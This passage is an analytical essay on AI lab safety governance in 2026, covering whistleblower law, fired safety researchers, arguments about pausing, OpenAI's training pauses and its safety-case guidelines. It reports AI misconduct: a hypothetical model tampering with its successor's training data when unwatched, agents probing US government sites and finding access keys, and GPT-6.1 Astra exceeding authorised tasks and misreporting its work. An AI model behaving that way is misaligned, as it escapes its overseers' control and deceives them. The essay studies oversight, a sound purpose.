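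The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, though an employee in San Francisco could not count on its protection. The directive protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. The directive also protects people who go public if earlier reports brought no adequate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a failed safety test might be a breach.

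Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the conduct is legal. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley's office reported that the bill has sponsors from both parties and that 22 groups wrote to the responsible committee in June 2025 to support it. The bill was still in that committee a year later.

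In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's agreed text on 8 December. Even if that text includes the amendment, the protections were not yet law on that date.

Employees of listed companies have one other federal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which courts have applied for more than twenty years, covers those who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee could rely on it if, for example, they reported that a listed developer had told investors a model passed a test it had failed.

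### Employees who say they were punished

In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineering leader at Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI's cofounder Jimmy Ba rejected his proposed safety measures and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. SB 53 was not yet in force then. In his complaint, Kim argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. As this wording suggests, a worker with a safety complaint may have to recast it as a complaint about lawbreaking.

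OpenAI fired a senior safety executive early in 2026 after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell from the timing alone whether a company invented a reason to fire a critic or the critic broke a rule.

The same difficulty arose on 1 October, when OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had been posting regularly about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring,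 and the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not say exactly what the three had done.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also feared OpenAI might go back on a recent safety commitment, which the company denied. OpenAI did start its embedded assessments six weeks later. But assessors rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who think a conversation with METR could end their careers will say less. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an assessor and letting someone independent review any dismissal that involves such a conversation.

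### The case for staying

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, makes the best-known argument for keeping worried people inside careless companies. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a rushed developer that pays lip service to AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, but they have little political influence, and the company tolerates them only as long as that is easier than firing them.

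Shlegeris thinks these ten could still substantially reduce the risk. They could gather evidence of danger, build safeguards and study how to make the company's models trustworthy. Their safeguards would have to use few resources and cause almost no extra work for anyone else, or the company would remove them. He sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Researchers elsewhere could help by designing methods that work with that little computing power.

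Several people who replied thought this too hopeful. One, citing his experience at Google, argued that almost no useful safety measure can be adopted without changing other people's work, though reviewing records of internal AI use after the fact might come close. He estimated that the group would get closer to 0.3 per cent of computing power. OpenAI's record supports their doubts. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the next year, saying the team had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI dissolved it.

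Another reply pointed out that a company worried about leaks might let only a small trusted group work on its most advanced AI. The ten could then be making an older model safer while others built a far more dangerous one out of their sight. This objection is more serious if, as Kokotajlo expects, secret projects come to need fewer people.

Shlegeris says he usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills, but he thinks one more person matters much less at Anthropic, where many employees would try to use reasonable safety methods. His argument gives a safety specialist at a careless company a good reason to stay, but much less reason to someone who mainly works on making the models more capable.

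### The case for leaving or refusing

Saunders starts from the possibility that employees are wrong about their own influence. Colleagues, money and selective information can all distort their judgement, so he prefers rules that would still work if they were mistaken. His eight principles are to:

1. seek the broadest legitimate authority for dangerous decisions
2. impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit
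3. have a plan for stopping a race
4. keep accurate information about how close the race is
5. weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risks of racing
6. seriously try alternatives
7. avoid giving power to people whom nobody can hold accountable
8. notice when one can no longer uphold these principles.

The eighth is about when to leave. Warning signs include having information withheld, losing access to people with power and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. Saunders thinks the safest default in that situation is to leave. He mentions the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 once it was clear that Germany would not build an atomic bomb. Rotblat's departure did not slow the project, but he spent the following decades campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared a Nobel Peace Prize for that work.

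Collective refusal is more powerful. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse military drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board that had fired Altman stepped down, and Altman returned within days. Staff can overrule a board when nearly all of them agree, but in that case they did so to defend the chief executive, and people worried about safety have never had comparable numbers.

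The second principle has drawn the most criticism. Saunders suggested that benefits only 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a dangerous action, but that ten times might, since people's estimates are often badly wrong. With the figures used earlier, a tenfold margin would be extremely strict for Magma. Deploying a safe system would cut the risk from other developers' AI from 30 per cent to 15. The total risk would therefore stay the same if Magma's own AI had about an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but a tenfold margin would let Magma deploy only if that chance was below about 1.8 per cent. At 5 per cent, Magma would have to wait and accept a 30 per cent risk, although deploying would lower the total to about 19 per cent.

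One critic objected that such a margin would prevent honest and responsible developers from acting while the others carried on, though he allowed that a rule with this effect might still be a good one. Saunders then dropped the tenfold margin for comparing chances of catastrophe and suggested requiring something like 95 per cent confidence that an action would do more good than harm, after allowing for bias. Another participant would look instead at how many disinterested people had examined the decision and how far they agreed. This last test is probably the most useful for an employee, who can much more easily find out whether anyone without shares in the company has seen the evidence than calculate whether the benefits are ten times the harms.

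Saunders also came to accept that someone might see a serious wrong, conclude that leaving would achieve nothing, and stay. Such a person should still decide in advance what would make them leave. An employee with $3 million in unvested shares has a motive to keep finding reasons to stay, so it would help to write the conditions down and give them to a friend outside the company.

### An engineer and a failed test

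Suppose an engineer at a large California developer finds that an unreleased model tampered with its successor's training data in three of 200 test runs, each time after seeing signs that nobody was watching. Her managers call the test artificial. In three weeks, they plan to let the model prepare training data without human review. If it does 10,000 such tasks a week and tampers at the same rate, it will tamper with 150 of them each week.

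The employee should first ask a colleague to reproduce the result, and ask her managers in writing why they are not worried. They may know of a monitor that catches the tampering. If they have only trained the model to pass this particular test, she has good reason to keep objecting. Saunders considers it unacceptably dangerous to patch a single behaviour without understanding it, because similar faults may remain.

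If their answer is poor, she should use the formal channel within the first week and ask for a delay until someone outside the team has examined the result. She cannot rely on the company's first monthly update on her report, because it could arrive after the model has started work. She should also see a lawyer early to find out whether her job counts as safety work under SB 53 and whether the company's plan violates its published framework.

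If nobody with authority has dealt with the problem by the end of the second week, she has good reason to go to the attorney general. Her report should describe both the danger and any broken promise, since SB 53 can protect her for reporting either one. She should not take documents home, because that would give the company a separate reason to fire her. She can instead tell officials the dates of the test runs and where the company keeps the records, so they know what to demand.

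Going public makes sense for an employee only if officials do nothing and the danger is close. She could then say what the model did and what the company refused to do, without revealing how the model was trained. If she resigns before reporting the fault, she will lose the access she needs to see whether it has been fixed, but in the meantime she can refuse to help deploy the model. If her managers turn out to have a monitor that catches the tampering, an internal report will have taken a few hours of their time, whereas every rival would have learned about the model from a newspaper story.

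## Whether to keep pace, slow down or stop

An employee who resigns over safety loses influence inside the company, but outsiders are more likely to believe them. A company that slows down makes a similar trade. Its speed also affects what it can risk disclosing and how people interpret its warnings.

A developer that keeps up with the leaders has the newest models to study, so it sees new kinds of misbehaviour early, and officials want to hear from it. But protecting its lead gives it more reason to hide its methods and hold back dual-use safety techniques. Its warnings are also less convincing, because people can see that it is doing the work it calls dangerous as fast as it can. A developer that stops competing can share safety techniques without worrying about its own position, though it should still guard its weights. But its evidence soon goes out of date, and a year after stopping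 it can only describe faults in models that its rivals have already replaced.

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, argued for keeping pace in *The Checklist* (2024). He wrote that until AI could replace people in any remote job, staying close to the frontier was perhaps Anthropic's top priority, subject to safety rules that might be very demanding. He argued that a company that ran short of computing power or missed an important new method would lose most of its chance to contribute. If it stayed near the frontier and was demonstrably safe, it could also show other companies that they could be safe without falling behind.

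### Clymer's plan

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer tries to work out when a careful company should change speed. He describes the paper as an informal summary of a worldview rather than a polished recommendation. Karnofsky's Magma was at least six months ahead of everyone else, but Clymer's version is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025. Its only aim is to prevent AI, or people using AI, from overthrowing democratic governments, and it will do dangerous things if they serve that aim.

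Clymer assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years, and that better software alone might then produce vastly superhuman AI within another year. He also assumes that Magma does not know how hard it is to make such AI safe. This last assumption matters because he thinks an attempt to shut everything down now is most promising if safety is very hard.

Magma could end up in one of three situations. In the first, AI replaces its researchers. Magma would need only an AI researcher that could do the remaining work of making superhuman AI safe as well as its staff would have. That AI would have to be at least as trustworthy as the staff and the institutions that hold them to account, and at least as good at anything that affects safety, including predicting how its work would affect society. For a while after the handover, people might still be able to discover and undo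 a mistake they had made.

The second possibility is a coordinated pause of more than about four months, which Clymer prefers to the other two. The third is that Magma slows down alone and lets its rivals overtake it decisively. Clymer calls this self-destruction, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has called it "self-immolation".

Several milestones lie on the way to the handover:

| Milestone | Clymer's definition |
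|---|---|
| Threefold speed-up | AI agents make AI software research three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems, which might make AI progress as a whole about 1.5 times as fast |
| First dangerous AI | If Magma thought only about speed, its AI would add a risk of extreme catastrophe of more than about 0.3 per cent |
| AI that outperforms the top human experts | AI can readily do all the software work of AI development |
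| Superdangerous AI | If Magma thought only about speed, the risk would be above 50 per cent |

Before the threefold speed-up, Clymer would have Magma develop more capable models at nearly full speed to gain better AI assistants, more convincing demonstrations of danger, more investment and more influence. He thought this added little risk at that stage, because models were probably not yet capable of causing an extreme catastrophe and other companies would not slow down just because Magma did. Later, moving fast becomes riskier and less useful, because the models are more dangerous, a still more capable model does little to make a demonstration more convincing, and Magma can't acquire many more chips in the few months that matter.

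For the same reason, he would spend most of the safety budget on preparing for future models rather than reducing risks from current ones. The first of three priorities for this preparation is raising awareness, and the second is getting ready to use AI for safety research. If AI makes that research ten times as fast for eight months, Magma will get 80 months of progress. But it would waste much of this if it could not tell good research from research that only looked good. It should therefore develop ways to check the work of AIs that do research, log everything they do on its servers, and learn how to judge whether a model is safe.

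Extreme security is the third priority, because some of the measures take years to put in place. Magma might have to persuade chipmakers to build protections into their chips, then test them thoroughly before production. Clymer favours measures that other developers can adopt easily, since thieves will target the least secure company. He also wants research on how to add extreme security quickly, because the political will for it may appear less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous.

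The weakest part of the plan is its turning point. Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research that the public cannot tell whether the company has passed the threefold mark. A company that wants to keep going also has a strong incentive to conclude that it has not.

Until then, Magma also looks just like a reckless company, since both are building as fast as they can. Clymer says his plan is not meant to be enforceable or to let a company justify its actions publicly. That is reasonable for a playbook, but it means Magma asks for a lot of trust at the stage when it does the least to earn it.

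### What to do after the speed-up

Clymer's rules for the later period depend on what other companies are doing. If a successful coordinated pause is plausible, Magma should always choose it. If a pause is unlikely and nobody is about to leave Magma decisively behind, it should aim to automate its research safely. If Magma is likely to be left behind, it should give up the race and spend much more on safety. Clymer is especially unsure of the last two rules.

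He argues that Magma should carry on while it is among the leaders, largely because this keeps its options open. It can continue relevant safety research and acquire computing power, and it can still give up later. This argument could justify carrying on forever, because at each stage the company can plan to stop at the next one. Publishing a condition for stopping would help, just as it helps employees to write down in advance what would make them resign.

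Suppose a company is six months behind a reckless rival that is about to remove people from AI development. The rival's AI could then improve so fast that within a few months nobody could correct its course. The trailing company's next model would arrive too late to matter, but its chips and staff would be useful now. Clymer suggests that the company might stop all work on capabilities, devote all its resources to making AI safe and controllable, and campaign as hard as it can for governments to intervene.

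If a company spends $10 billion a year, 5 per cent of it on safety, its annual safety budget is $500 million. If it spent everything on safety for six months, it would spend $5 billion, the equivalent of ten years of that budget. In practice it would get less than ten years' worth of results, because engineers who build products can't all become safety researchers immediately, and investors might withdraw their money or try to replace the management.

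One commenter on *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* expected the most important players to ignore a warning from a trailing company like Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. Even if OpenAI, which he considered the leader, shut down and announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, he thought there was perhaps a 15 per cent chance that they would listen. Another commenter replied that a company should spend its remaining assets on research or lobbying rather than simply close. This is the better version of Clymer's advice, because the research would still be useful even if nobody heeded the warning.

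### The case for stopping and the case against restraint

MIRI and campaign groups such as PauseAI believe that no developer should be working towards superintelligence. Their main argument is that nobody knows how to control it. If a superintelligence would probably kill everyone no matter who built it, a careful company gains almost nothing by building it first.

The disagreement with Clymer is mostly about how hard safety is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90 per cent if a careless company builds transformative AI first and 85 per cent if Magma does, and the chance of an international halt, which would remove the risk, is 10 per cent if Magma keeps racing and 20 per cent if it stops in protest. The total risk is 76.5 per cent if Magma races and 72 per cent if it stops, so it should stop. If safety is easier, and the risks are 30 per cent with the careless company and 15 per cent with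 Magma, the total is 13.5 per cent if Magma races and 24 per cent if it stops. Magma's protest raises the chance of a halt by 10 percentage points in both cases, but its greater care reduces the risk by 5 points in the first case and 15 in the second.

Some people also object on moral grounds that a company has no right to impose such a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, even if others would impose a larger one. Clymer rules out this objection by giving Magma the single aim of minimising risk. One commenter on his plan replied that it is easy to be "moral" and say "stop", but that doing so may not help. This reply works better against a company that merely walks away than against MIRI, whose researchers have described in detail how governments could enforce a halt on everyone.

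The opposite objection is that restraint lets someone worse take the lead. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and note that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. They also argue that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

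How far this is true depends on how long the company holds back. The developer in the earlier example can spare three months of its lead, and a two-week pause would use up about a sixth of that. The objection is much stronger against stopping for a year. Someone who believes the lead is large will find the objection harder to make, since a large lead is what makes it safe to slow down.

### What a pause tells an official

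A company that pauses may fall behind its competitors but gain credibility. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company's warning about AI is sincere, and that 40 per cent of sincere companies would pause their work, compared with 5 per cent of insincere ones. Out of 1,000 such companies, 120 of the 300 sincere ones and 35 of the 700 insincere ones would pause. An official who sees a company pause should therefore raise the estimate to about 77 per cent.

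The company might instead only issue a statement, which 90 per cent of sincere companies and 80 per cent of insincere ones would do. Then 270 sincere companies and 560 insincere ones would issue it, so the official's estimate should rise to only about 33 per cent. The statement provides almost no evidence of sincerity because an insincere company gives up so little by issuing it.

A company's warning loses some credibility, but not much, if the company does not pause. Of the 845 companies that carry on, 180 (about 21 per cent) are sincere. Most sincere companies carry on too, for reasons like Bowman's and Clymer's.

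Clymer's advice to a trailing company therefore looks weaker. He is right that pausing would make the company's plea for a slowdown more credible. But a trailing company gives up less by pausing, so insincere companies in that position are more likely to do it. A pause by the leader would be the most convincing, because the leader has the strongest reasons not to pause. If 20 per cent of insincere trailing companies would pause, instead of 5 per cent, a pause would raise the official's estimate to only about 46 per cent.

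A pause can persuade an official that a company believes its own warning, but the company may be wrong, so the official still needs evidence that the danger is real.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. In 2024, Bowman described this pause as a halt to releasing models, training more capable ones, or both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that other companies' early policies also set conditions for halting development.

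In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whether or not other developers did. Its new policy separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful developers would lose their ability to do useful safety research. According to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

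This reasoning resembles Clymer's advice to a company among the leaders, and it may well be right about a long pause. Bowman had also warned that rules strict enough to trigger a clearly unwarranted pause would carry a "huge cost" and threaten the company's credibility. But he proposed a demanding test for such a policy, the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses fears of catastrophe. If another developer adopted the policy and put someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense, the policy should still make that developer behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious to everyone.

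The new promise does badly on this test. A sceptical executive could always decide that the company was not in the lead or that the risk was not significant, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise.

Withdrawing the commitment spared Anthropic a possible future pause but damaged its reputation, as November's statement calling the company unsafe showed. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model shows that it will sometimes hold back without having promised to. But officials and rivals can plan on a promised pause before it happens, whereas they usually learn of a voluntary delay only once the company has decided on it.

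### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Six months later, OpenAI acted on the kind of commitment that Anthropic had withdrawn. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its unreleased Astra model might be at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to pause development at that level to work on safeguards, and describes the pause as the company's first for safety reasons. OpenAI said the break-in at Hugging Face had made the new measures more urgent but had not directly prompted them.

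OpenAI paused only part of its model development. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

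OpenAI says its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the models being monitored. If a company only ran monitored models, monitoring would use a sixth of its computing power, equivalent to two months' work every year. The true share is smaller, because OpenAI also uses computing power for other things. Even so, a company could lose more work to permanent safeguards like these than to a two-week pause, though the safeguards attract much less attention and so do less for its credibility.

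The pause under the framework gave OpenAI time for safety work but did not delay Astra for long. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI prepared to release it with stronger safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra came out that month.

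Officials had reason to discount this pause as a signal, since many insincere companies would also have paused after a notorious break-in. If 80 per cent of sincere companies and 50 per cent of insincere ones would have done so, an official who had put the chance that OpenAI was sincere at 30 per cent should have raised it to only about 41 per cent. California still sued OpenAI three months later.

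OpenAI paused again in late September, this time stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It did so in response to the agent that had reached an outside chatbot. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). In one case, agents had found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education, but they gathered only public information.

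OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. It resumed after about six days. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gave outsiders some account of what the pause was for. It described stronger containment for training and testing, which the company had attacked using its best models.

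Together, the August and September pauses lasted about 20 days, or 5 to 6 per cent of a year. That is close to the largest slowdown Clymer would accept from Magma even before the threefold speed-up. Neither pause stopped all of OpenAI's research. They were significant as precedents, but short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wants for studying today's models.

President Trump gave the clearest government response. After agreeing with President Xi that week to share information about AI dangers, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", Condon reported. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown by then, but Condon mentions no rival that stopped training in response. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had spoken of the need to prepare for similar development outside the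 company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That suggests OpenAI did not expect its pause to slow other developers.

### The shelved model

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

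When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up what was expected to be a major improvement, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But its customers already had other new models, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so customers waited about a month longer for an upgrade.

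The decision is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears. By Karnofsky's test, commercial motives could partly justify it, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The decision also left OpenAI free to use the model internally, where the same faults could do harm.

Explaining the decision was useful in itself because other developers learned that a more capable model can be less honest than its predecessor, and which two kinds of behaviour to test for, without learning how OpenAI had trained the model. Ray, Gangwar and Kanchwala do not report any rival delaying a model or any government changing a rule in response.

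### Safety cases before further training

The same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power, but the company calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings surprises.

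OpenAI's guidelines give several people the power to stop a training run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains that someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each has a veto. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

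Giving each reviewer a veto is much stricter than requiring a majority vote. If three reviewers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerous run, a veto has a 66 per cent chance of stopping it and a majority vote has a 22 per cent chance. A veto also blocks more safe runs, about one in seven if each reviewer has an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to one. But the reviewers are not independent, because they work for the same chief executive and all benefit if the company does well. A company run by the sceptic in Bowman's test could appoint three people who would never object.

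The guidelines also require training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule might not have helped on 20 September, when someone began reviewing the alert promptly but the company was slow to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had already told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. The automatic stop it had adopted by November suits such cases better.

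OpenAI has not said how much the guidelines will cost, though longer training cycles and higher compliance costs are expected. Publishing them required little sacrifice, so they will count as a costly signal only if the company cancels or delays a valuable training run because of them and lets outsiders confirm it. The guidelines support outside confirmation by calling for auditors to have enough access to check a safety case, and for the company to publish its findings after a serious incident.

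Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier developer to carry out a similar assessment. Without such a law, a rival can copy the parts of OpenAI's guidelines that make its own training more reliable and skip the reviews that would slow it down.
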